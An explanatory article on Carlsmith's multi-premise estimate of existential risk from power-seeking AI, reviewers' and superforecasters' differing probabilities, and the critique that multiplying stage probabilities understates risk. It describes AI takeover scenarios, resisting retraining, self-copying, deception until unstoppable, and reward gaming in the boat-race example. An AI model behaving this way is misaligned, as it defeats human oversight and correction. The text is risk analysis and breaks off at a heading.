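# Carlsmith's multi-step estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI, and the dispute over multiplying stage probabilities

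## What does Carlsmith's report argue, and how does it reach 5 percent?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. Extinction is one example, and a world in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future may be another. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke one version of the argument for concern into six premises, assigned each a probability, and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent. Reviewers who worked through the same six premises reached widely differing estimates, and some critics hold that multiplying stages pushes an estimate down regardless of the true risk.

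Joseph Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy, joined the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy at the start of 2019. He worked on its new Worldview Investigations team, which examined and wrote down the beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes, especially its beliefs about AI. In a late 2025 post about leaving the organization, Carlsmith recalled that an early goal of the team was for thoughtful outsiders who did not trust the staff to still be able to follow their reasoning about AI, and either be persuaded or show where it was wrong. That goal explains much of the form of the 2021 report, which lists its premises so that a reader who finds 5 percent absurd can identify the premise responsible.

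### Credences and the chain rule

The numbers in the report are credences. A credence is a person's subjective probability that a claim is true, and nobody can check one against a long run of similar cases when the claim is about a single future. All but the first are also conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of a claim on the assumption that certain other claims are true. The chain rule of probability joins them:

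P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds even when the claims depend on one another. If A makes B much more likely, P(B given A) is high. But whoever supplies the numbers has to imagine that the earlier claims are true. To give a figure for the fifth premise, Carlsmith had to suppose that the first four had already come true and judge what would probably happen next, in a world that may look very little like the present one.

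### The systems the argument is about

Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their environment well enough that the system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but does not qualify, because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not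 qualify either, unless it chooses the plan in order to promote some objective. Carlsmith deliberately made the definition less demanding than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening. He asks readers to remember this when they assign their own probabilities.

Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. A program that runs an electrical grid and, because of faulty objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during storms is misaligned and may do real harm, but it does not try to gain or keep power. Carlsmith's concern is misaligned power-seeking, such as a system copying itself without permission or resisting attempts to retrain it.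 A system is *practically PS-aligned* (PS for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it would actually receive if deployed. Full PS-alignment would require the same on every input that the basic physical conditions of the universe allow. The practical standard is much weaker and depends on circumstances as well as on the system, since a system that would seize power given the right opportunity still meets the standard if that opportunity never arises.

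Power helps with nearly any objective, so a system that pursues the wrong goal and understands its situation will usually have some incentive to stay switched on, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goals. This hypothesis, called instrumental convergence, is the reason to expect power-seeking. Carlsmith points to a small demonstration by OpenAI, which trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for seeing or staying unseen. The agents learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith admits that the hypothesis could fail because training might produce systems that never consider such plans, though he thinks it would be risky to rely on this in a system that understands how power would help it. He names this step as one of the places where his abstractions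 are most likely to mislead. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also challenges this step, arguing that the mathematical results offered in support of instrumental convergence do not establish it in the form that the argument needs.

### The six premises

Every premise has a deadline of 2070, which Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

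| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
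| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spends the least effort on timelines, and invites readers to use their own figure. His 65 percent relied on earlier work at Open Philanthropy, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65 percent. It also relied on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038 as of April 2021. The expert opinion available to him was inconsistent. Surveyed researchers gave a median probability above 30 or above 50 percent, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but only 3 or 10 percent that labor would be fully automated by the same year. Carlsmith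 could imagine going somewhat below 65 percent, but thought anything under 10 would be "weirdly confident".

Carlsmith expects incentives to build APS systems mainly because they would be useful. Running a company or a research program seems to call for planning with a broad picture of the world, and people will want to automate such work. The cheapest way to build a capable system might also happen to produce planning and awareness, even if no one sought them. Carlsmith counts this as an incentive too, just as demand for tables creates an incentive to make flammable tables if those are the cheapest. He puts 20 percent on the other side because many of these tasks may not need an APS system. Collections of narrow programs might do them, or networks that do not plan in the relevant sense. He is wary of his own intuitions here, since claims of the form "humans use this ability for the task,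 so a machine will need it too" have, in his view, a poor record. Self-driving cars, for instance, work with little broader understanding of their surroundings.

Premise 3 is a comparison, which makes it harder to think about than whether alignment is difficult. Carlsmith gives two main grounds for pessimism. First, developers steer a system with proxies for what they want, and strong optimization tends to make the proxy diverge from the real aim. For example, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Second, even a perfect measure of good behavior may select a system with some other goal. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows. Since developers search for systems that perform well without understanding how they work inside, they may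 not notice either fault. On the other hand, he thinks that training hard against observable power-seeking might help a lot, that fifty years is a long time to make progress, and that a system which would misbehave must still look attractive enough for someone to deploy it. Successful deception would make it look attractive, but that is a rather specific behavior, and people will be watching for it. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems, and fear of liability or backlash to make companies careful. He gives the premise a probability of 40 percent.

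The probability rises again for premise 4, to 65 percent, because it assumes the earlier premises hold, and those conditions are so unfavorable. If there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and misaligned ones are easier to make and still tempting to use, some less responsible developers will probably use them, and others will feel pressure to follow or be left behind. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a comparison. The damage threshold, a total of one trillion 2021 dollars, is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. He went no higher than 65 percent mostly because earlier, smaller failures could serve as warnings. For the premise to hold, the world must have seen such warnings and failed to respond adequately, even though nearly everyone has an interest in avoiding a trillion-dollar mistake.

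Carlsmith does not think premise 4 leads automatically to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. A serious incident could prompt recalls, new laws, or even global bans on some kinds of system. He notes that countries cut back nuclear power after high-profile accidents and that people have mostly avoided human cloning. These corrections work best if capabilities grow gradually. They could fail if AI development itself becomes automated and speeds up, if using safe methods makes cautious developers fall behind, or if misaligned systems behave well for years after deployment because open defiance is not yet worth the risk. Reaching premise 4 would also be evidence that the world handles these problems badly. Carlsmith puts the probability of disempowerment at 40 percent, given the earlier premises.

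Carlsmith gives 95 percent to the last premise, that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he has not thought about it very much. He doubts that all sufficiently intelligent systems would converge on good values, since a program built to lose at chess does not start playing to win as it gets smarter. The outcome might also seem less bad if the systems in charge were conscious and flourishing. Carlsmith is open to humans eventually sharing power with AI systems, but he wants people to choose that path knowingly, and the premise concerns disempowerment that nobody chose.

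The intermediate products are also forecasts. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates imply a chance of at least 13.5 percent, about one in seven, that power-seeking AI would do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The two premises he put at 40 percent reduce the total most, together dividing it by 6.25, while the other four together divide it by only about 3. If he had put those two premises at 60 percent and changed nothing else, the product would have been 11.6 percent.

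### How firmly Carlsmith held the number

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate is not very stable. When he used low-end and then high-end probabilities for his six premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood and whichever considerations he had in mind. He called this instability a reason not to put much weight on the figures, and added that the upper part of the range might be more worrying. He also said the premises were too loosely worded to serve as questions in a prediction market. He gave numbers anyway because two people can agree on a phrase like "significant risk" while meaning quite different things.

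Strictly, the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system too weak to count as APS might seek power. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for cases like these, though he conceded that the adjustment was unprincipled. He left out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people or misaligned systems do damage without seeking power, so his 5 percent covers only part of the existential risk from AI.

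Carlsmith also had more general doubts. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he had a background sense that such visions of the future are usually wrong. The people he talked to most about the subject were also friends and colleagues heavily selected for being worried. He tried, "hazily", to allow for both in his numbers. He also warned that multi-step arguments carry their own biases, and added an appendix that reworks the argument with fewer premises.

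### The rise to above 10 percent

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10 percent. He did not update the 2021 probabilities for the six premises, which still multiply to 5 percent. In March 2023, he announced a version less than half as long, written for an Oxford University Press volume on longtermism (Carlsmith 2023, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*). In the shorter version's conclusion, he again gives a figure "greater than 10%", this time for the risk that he will live to see humanity permanently disempowered. He still thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible within his lifetime.

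Two months later, Carlsmith (2023) explained in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that he had realized fairly soon after publication that 5 percent was too low. He had put the probability of APS systems becoming feasible at 65 percent and the overall risk at 5.1 percent. Dividing the second by the first gives a risk of just under 8 percent if such systems become feasible, which implies a 92 percent chance that things would be all right. When he imagined actually facing a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel that calm.

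Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with a made-up case. Someone is 80 percent sure that a coming model, GPT-6 in his example, will be "scary smart". This person puts the chance of doom at 20 percent if it is and 10 percent if it is not, for an overall estimate of 18 percent. But on actually encountering the scary model, the same person would put the chance of doom at 50 percent. Using 50 instead of 20 from the start, with the other numbers unchanged, would have given 42 percent. The original estimate was too low because the person gave the 20 percent figure without seriously imagining that the model was scary smart.

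This is a mistake only if the later, more frightened judgment is the better one, and Carlsmith grants that it may not be. Someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash much more likely once on the plane, but has no reason to adopt that estimate beforehand. Carlsmith calls it a judgment call, but with AI he trusts his future self more because that self will have seen more, and he would defer to it equally if it turned out to be less afraid.

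Changes of mind like his can also be checked more formally. A consistent reasoner's present credence must equal the average of the credences he expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If the present credence is p, and there is a chance q that it will grow to x times p, that possibility alone contributes q × x × p to the average. The average cannot exceed p, so q cannot exceed 1/x. Nobody should therefore think it more than 50 percent likely that a credence will double. Carlsmith more than doubled his soon after publishing, a change he should have considered less likely than not in 2021. An unlikely change can still be justified, and he allows that he may have received enough worrying evidence in between. He also allows that he may just have been wrong, in which case he thinks it best to admit it.

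Even on his old numbers, Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate should have risen as he grew more confident that APS systems were coming. He illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill. The risk of death starts at 8 percent and rises to 10 percent once the hoped-for "no waterfall" sign fails to appear. But complete certainty that APS systems were coming would have raised the product of his six premises only to about 8 percent. To get past 10 percent, he must have changed his mind about a later premise or made a larger allowance for scenarios the premises don't cover. The essay treats the risk as a whole, so readers can't tell which.

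Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 for Anthropic, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Just before he started, he wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He had spent much of the previous year setting out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent systems safe, and the work had left him more pessimistic. He summarizes the plan as either getting lucky or having less capable, possibly unreliable AI systems solve the problem quickly, under commercial and geopolitical pressure. This later estimate has no deadline and is not limited to misaligned power-seeking, so it covers a broader range of outcomes than his 5 percent estimate from 2021.

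## Which numbers did other readers give, and on which premises do they disagree?

Open Philanthropy asked people to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and, with their permission, published twelve of the reviews, several with his replies. The reviewers include philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, and two are anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

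Reviewers filled in a form that covered the report premise by premise. In Ben Garfinkel's copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, each premise has a summary of Carlsmith's reasons, a question about whether they are persuasive, and a request for a rough probability, assuming the earlier premises hold. Open Philanthropy wanted only a rough idea of each reviewer's views. A footnote explained the probabilities using bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10 percent likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than if the event happens.

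Reviewers read Carlsmith's figures in the report, which may have pulled some of their answers toward his. Four of the twelve gave the incentives premise the same probability he did, 80 percent, and Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, matched him on three consecutive premises.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used a three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix. That version drops the premise about incentives and merges the last three premises into one. Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave estimates for all six premises and added an estimate of 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

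| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% (ambiguous) | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (may have misread the premise) | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
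| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
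| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% (above the product of his premises) |
| Soares | 85% | not used | 95% (given timelines only) | 95% for 4 to 6 together | | | over 77% |

David Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. On alignment difficulty, Thorstad's estimate is 0.1 percent and Carlsmith's is 40 percent, a factor of 400. On disempowerment, Thorstad's is 0.5 percent and Carlsmith's is 40 percent, a factor of 80. Together these two premises account for a factor of 32,000, and the other four account for the remaining factor of about 7. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40 percent for both premises, his total would be 0.7 percent, slightly higher than Aschenbrenner's.

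David Wallace and Anonymous 1 both arrive at a total of 2 percent, but they disagree sharply on the premises. Wallace thinks APS systems by 2070 are unlikely (10 percent), but that high-impact failures are almost certain (95 percent) if the first three premises hold. Anonymous 1 gives 90 percent for timelines and 10 percent for failures, partly from optimism that early warnings and feedback would prevent the worst. If APS systems became feasible and neither reviewer changed any other number, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17 percent (counting his missing last premise as certain), while Anonymous 1's would be about 2.5 percent.

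Long timelines don't explain the low totals of Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner in the same way. Even if APS systems were certain to become feasible, their totals would rise only to about 1.4 and 2.1 percent, compared with 8 percent for Carlsmith. They disagree with him mainly about alignment and about what happens after something goes wrong.

### Whether training would produce power-seekers

In his review, Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, which is Carlsmith's reason for expecting AI systems to seek power. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks anyone arguing for catastrophe therefore has to show not only that power is useful to AI systems, but also that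 many of them would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad expects some misalignment, but he points out that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned too. He thinks the standard examples of training gone wrong involve simple systems, or goals stated more crudely than an advanced system would need. In one well-known scenario, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors in order to run trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused on moral grounds. That is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do because, as he says himself, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so. He also argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim, which is a weaker conclusion than his estimate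 that alignment difficulty has a one in a thousand chance of being true.

Christian Tarsney, whose total was close to Carlsmith's, has since used decision theory to formalize the question in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction.

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, called premise 3 the most important point of disagreement. He accepts that most possible goals, if pursued perfectly by a system with a detailed enough model of the world, would recommend harmful ways of gaining power. But he doubts that this helps much in predicting which goals training will produce. He imagines a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning the engine on makes a vast number of trips possible, so almost any set of preferences over trips would favor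 turning it on. Yet a trainer who wants the engine off can give negative feedback whenever it starts, and the car will soon learn to leave it off. Finer speed controls would make starting the engine even more useful for reaching different outcomes, but they wouldn't make the training harder.

Garfinkel acknowledges that real systems are more complicated. A system trained in an environment with only one fire exit might learn to avoid that exit without learning to avoid others. But he thinks generalization would have to fail much more badly for a system consistently punished for violence to conquer the world. He would expect a system to make many clumsy attempts at conquest on the way from helpful assistant to competent conqueror, and people to notice them. He allows that planning might hide these attempts, if the system rehearsed them in an internal simulation that nobody could read. He leaves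 open whether making an AI system safe takes a lot of careful engineering, like making a plane that is unlikely to crash, or very little, like making a pair of pants that is unlikely to explode.

Carlsmith largely accepted the possibility, described by Garfinkel, that training might remove bad forms of power-seeking even while leaving other goals imperfect. He replied that this was one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that people would reward good behavior that came from bad motives. For example, a science AI might acquire the goal of learning as much as possible, realize that it could learn more if nobody could stop it, and behave well until nobody could. Feedback would reinforce the scheming along with the good behavior. Carlsmith said he would feel a lot better if he knew that this kind of deception would never occur.

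Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assigns 95 percent to the premise about alignment difficulty. He thinks alignment only has to be too hard to finish in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one, which doesn't require it to be extraordinarily hard. He compares "maybe it won't be very hard" to a programmer's hope that new code won't have bugs. He also expects the people involved to handle the period badly. In one of his scenarios, developers find their AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop appearing, which removes only the visible signs.

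Carlsmith replied that a discovery like that would cause a much bigger reaction. He expected researchers to have increasingly useful AI tools and years to work with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He also pointed out that some forms of public incompetence might reduce the risk, such as a backlash against small accidents or a general suspicion of strange technology. He explained the gap between his number and Soares's by saying that he gives more weight to the optimistic possibility on many separate questions, from the speed of AI progress to the ease of alignment, and that those weights add up.

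### Whether people could stop them

Aschenbrenner gives the same probabilities as Carlsmith for alignment difficulty (40 percent) and a trillion-dollar failure (65 percent), but disagrees with him about the later stages. He argues that the world is already full of powerful agents with bad or indifferent aims, such as China and Amazon, and that competition keeps them in check. A misaligned AI, he says, would face rival systems, specialized cyber-defense programs and governments able to cut off its computing power, if necessary by intercepting shipments of chips and bombing data centers. If anything, he finds society too cautious about new technology, citing the pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine over very rare side effects. He thinks a takeover would require either an extremely sudden jump in capability or many systems deceiving people in similar ways for years.

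Carlsmith answered that humans could lose control even if no single AI took over. No one person rules the world, and people compete with each other, but chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans as a whole. Several AI systems could likewise hold one another in check while leaving people powerless. Their failures wouldn't need any coordination, because if nobody knew how to build aligned APS systems, everyone building them would be building misaligned ones. He also doubted that cutting off computing power would be simple, since training takes far more of it than running the finished system, and a rogue system could buy it, steal it or persuade people to provide it. The chimpanzee comparison answers the argument from competition, but it assumes that the gap in ability between AI and humans becomes very large. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous systems to come quite late, when people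 have more experience and other advanced AI to help them.

Aschenbrenner also puts the last premise at only 50 percent. He thinks that if people could have stopped a takeover and didn't, the AI was probably only slightly misaligned, perhaps pursuing economic growth and neglecting opera. It might even have better values than humans. Carlsmith thought that in most of these cases people would have wanted to stop it and been unable to. He also expected economic growth and human welfare to diverge once a powerful system was maximizing one of them.

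Soares doubts that people will get much chance to learn from failures. He thinks a system needs high-quality reasoning more than physical resources to gain a decisive advantage, and that this ability could arrive abruptly, since a design for nanomachines that is 90 percent complete does not do 90 percent of the damage. So he expects only a narrow range of systems to be strong enough to cause a disaster but weak enough for people to correct. Most of the survival probability in his estimate comes from the chance that there is more time than he expects.

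Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for APS systems was 2030, also focused on warnings. Much of the optimism he encountered depended on a frightening but survivable accident, and he saw many ways that such an accident might never happen. He put the probability of disempowerment at 95 percent if high-impact failures did occur. After he and Carlsmith discussed timelines at some length, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of APS systems by 2030 and Carlsmith gave 20 percent. Kokotajlo thought this difference hardly mattered for decisions, while Carlsmith thought it might matter quite a lot.

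Lifland considers the number of developers a major reason for concern. Even if one team uses its system safely, another could deploy a dangerous one later, so avoiding disaster means reaching a situation in which nobody does. He suggested that the major developers might agree to slow down, or that safe, less capable AI could police the others. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a situation was important and that the report could say so more clearly. He resisted a broader suggestion to start the estimate from the conditions for a good future, because that would bring in human misuse of AI and other subjects outside the report.

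### The superforecasters

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment completed a similar exercise with superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts on resolved questions. Open Philanthropy paid for it. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their first answers separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023, and Good Judgment took the median of the final answers.

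The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, with medians of 80 percent for timelines, 90 for incentives and 58 for alignment difficulty. They gave much lower probabilities to the rest, with medians of 25 percent for high-impact failures, 5 for disempowerment and 40 for catastrophe. Multiplying the first four medians gives about a 10 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5. Like Aschenbrenner, they disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what would happen after such a failure, because they expected people to recover. Their median for the whole argument was 1 percent.

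They also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 percent. This is compatible with the 1 percent, since it covers another 130 years and assumes that AGI arrives. They gave AGI by 2070 only a 40 percent chance, half their figure for APS systems. The two are defined differently, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference is enough to justify so large a gap.

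Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone on questions so far in the future, where superforecasters have less of a record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. The last premise seemed to him largely a matter of ethics, which gave him less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Still, higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, so he accepted that lower ones had to count against his view. Those are reasonable grounds for a limited change, though the superforecasters disagreed with him most on disempowerment, which is a question of what would happen rather than of ethics.

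Carlsmith also drew on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate Forecasting Research Institute project in which superforecasters and subject experts exchanged views. He took the tournament and Good Judgment's project as evidence that superforecasters reach lower numbers than his even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A tournament participant objected that most superforecasters there had not done so, and that in the participant's group "barely any arguing happened". This objection weakens the tournament as evidence for Carlsmith's claim, but it does not apply to Good Judgment's reviewers, who worked through a long questionnaire on the report itself.

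### AI safety leaders in 2026

People attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work, gave much higher numbers in a survey that February. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34.1 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent. Nobody gave a probability below 5 percent, Carlsmith's original estimate.

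The survey question was considerably broader than Carlsmith's. It allowed thirty more years, included causes other than AI, and counted permanent disempowerment whether or not the result was an existential catastrophe. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Respondents also expected AGI early, and their median date for a 50 percent chance of it was 2033. But even certainty about timelines would not close the gap with Carlsmith's 2021 estimate.

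Most respondents had chosen to work on existential risk because they already thought it serious. A critic of the survey added that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, and had given them memos promoting some of those views. The organizers accepted that the group was selected, but thought the critic overstated the memos' influence. The 25 percent figure is therefore good evidence of how worried this community is, but much weaker evidence of what a broader group would conclude from Carlsmith's premises.

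## Is multiplying stage probabilities a fallacy?

Five years before Carlsmith's report, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the method Carlsmith uses. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. In a March 2016 Facebook essay, he described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they list the stages leading to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a misleadingly small number. Yudkowsky thinks the method can make almost anything look improbable, and he advises against using it at all.

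His objection has three parts. First, people should estimate each stage's probability as if all the previous stages had happened, but they tend to keep picturing the world they originally expected. Second, they ignore alternative routes, so they include stages that the outcome may not require. Third, they favor middling probabilities, so a longer list of stages gives a smaller product whatever the subject. He adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

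### Nate Silver and the six stages of doom

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver estimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination in an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages Trump had to survive as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded to 2.

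By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75 percent chance of the nomination. Silver had given each of the two remaining stages 50 percent, which implied a 25 percent chance. To match the markets, he would have needed about 80 percent for one and 90 percent for the other, numbers that would have sounded overconfident the previous summer. Trump went on to win the nomination.

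The outcome alone is weak evidence against the 2 percent estimate, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky concedes that a low starting probability might have been reasonable. His better evidence is the gap between 25 and 75 percent, because it concerns what Silver should have expected after four successes. But the markets are only another opinion, and a single nomination cannot show which figure was right. Yudkowsky also picked the case after the forecast had failed, so it doesn't show how often forecasts of this kind are right.

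Multiplication may also have contributed less to Silver's mistake than Yudkowsky suggests. In a post-mortem that May, Silver said the biggest problem was the lack of a formal statistical model. According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, FiveThirtyEight had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers little data. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees about the missing model but thinks the data had long pointed to Trump. If so, Silver would probably have gone wrong with a direct estimate too.

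Wang also discusses Silver's suggestion that the starting probability should have been 10 to 12 percent. Six equal stages give 11 percent if each has a probability of about 69 percent. Using 50 percent instead does not look like a terrible mistake at any one stage, but it made the total seven times too small.

Silver's errors were probably connected. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* (2016) reports that some of his early analysis followed *The Party Decides*, which holds that a successful candidate must be electable and share the party's positions. By January, Silver was wondering whether the theory was wrong or the Republican Party had stopped functioning. Either would have helped Trump at every stage, so Trump's survival of the early stages was evidence about the later ones. Giving every stage a flat 50 percent ignores that evidence. Silver did take some of it into account as the race went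 on. In early January, before any state had voted, he gave Trump a 12 or 13 percent chance, whereas multiplying 50 percent for each of the four stages from Iowa onward would have given only 6 percent.

Alternative routes mattered less in this case. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, which Arbital cites as a stage that turned out not to be needed. But removing one stage raises Silver's product only from 1.6 to 3.1 percent, and Yudkowsky wrote in his original essay that this part of the objection was not critical.

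### How the conditioning error works

A hypothetical case shows how large the error can get. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and nobody knows which is real. Each of six stages has an 80 percent chance of success in the favorable world and a 20 percent chance in the unfavorable one. Within either world, the stages are independent.

Before anything happens, the chance of passing any stage is 50 percent, the average of 80 and 20. Someone who considers the stages one at a time will answer 50 percent six times and multiply the answers to get 1.6 percent. That is too low, because each success makes the favorable world more likely, which raises the chance of passing the next stage.

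| Stage | Chance that this is the favorable world, given the passes so far | Chance of passing this stage | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 34% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 76.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 79.1% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 79.8% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% |

After five passes, the chance of passing the sixth stage is almost 80 percent. The true chance of passing all six, judged from the start, is 13.1 percent. Averaging the two worlds gives the same figure, since the chance of six passes is 26.2 percent in the favorable world and nearly zero in the other. The person who answered 50 percent every time got a total that was too low by a factor of more than eight, although each answer was correct for that stage considered alone.

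People who know to condition each stage on the earlier ones can still adjust too little. Suppose someone gives the first stage 50 percent and, remembering to condition, raises the other five to 60. The product is 3.9 percent, still less than a third of the right answer. Yudkowsky thinks people who know about conditional probability, as Silver certainly did, usually make this mistake. Imagining a surprise changes their estimates much less than actually being surprised would. Carlsmith's later story about the "scary smart" GPT-6 describes the same difficulty.

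Ignoring the connection between stages makes the total too low if success at one stage raises the probability of success at the next, as it does here, and too high if it lowers that probability.

### How caution lowers the total

Middling probabilities distort the total even when the stages are independent. Suppose someone is nearly sure of an outcome but thinks it arrogant to put any stage above 90 percent. Their total can be at most 53 percent with six stages, 28 percent with twelve, and 12 percent with twenty, even though the outcome is the same. If they put each of the six stages at 99 percent, the total would be 94 percent.

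Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. They know that events people call 90 percent likely tend to happen less often than that, so they lower every estimate. Doing this once might be sensible, but doing it at every stage compounds the correction when the probabilities are multiplied.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general claim that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers, using AI takeover as its example. Its author is 75 percent confident that the post's claims are largely correct. The arithmetic above supports a weaker claim, because it shows what follows if people condition too little or avoid high numbers, but not how often they do either.

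### The replies

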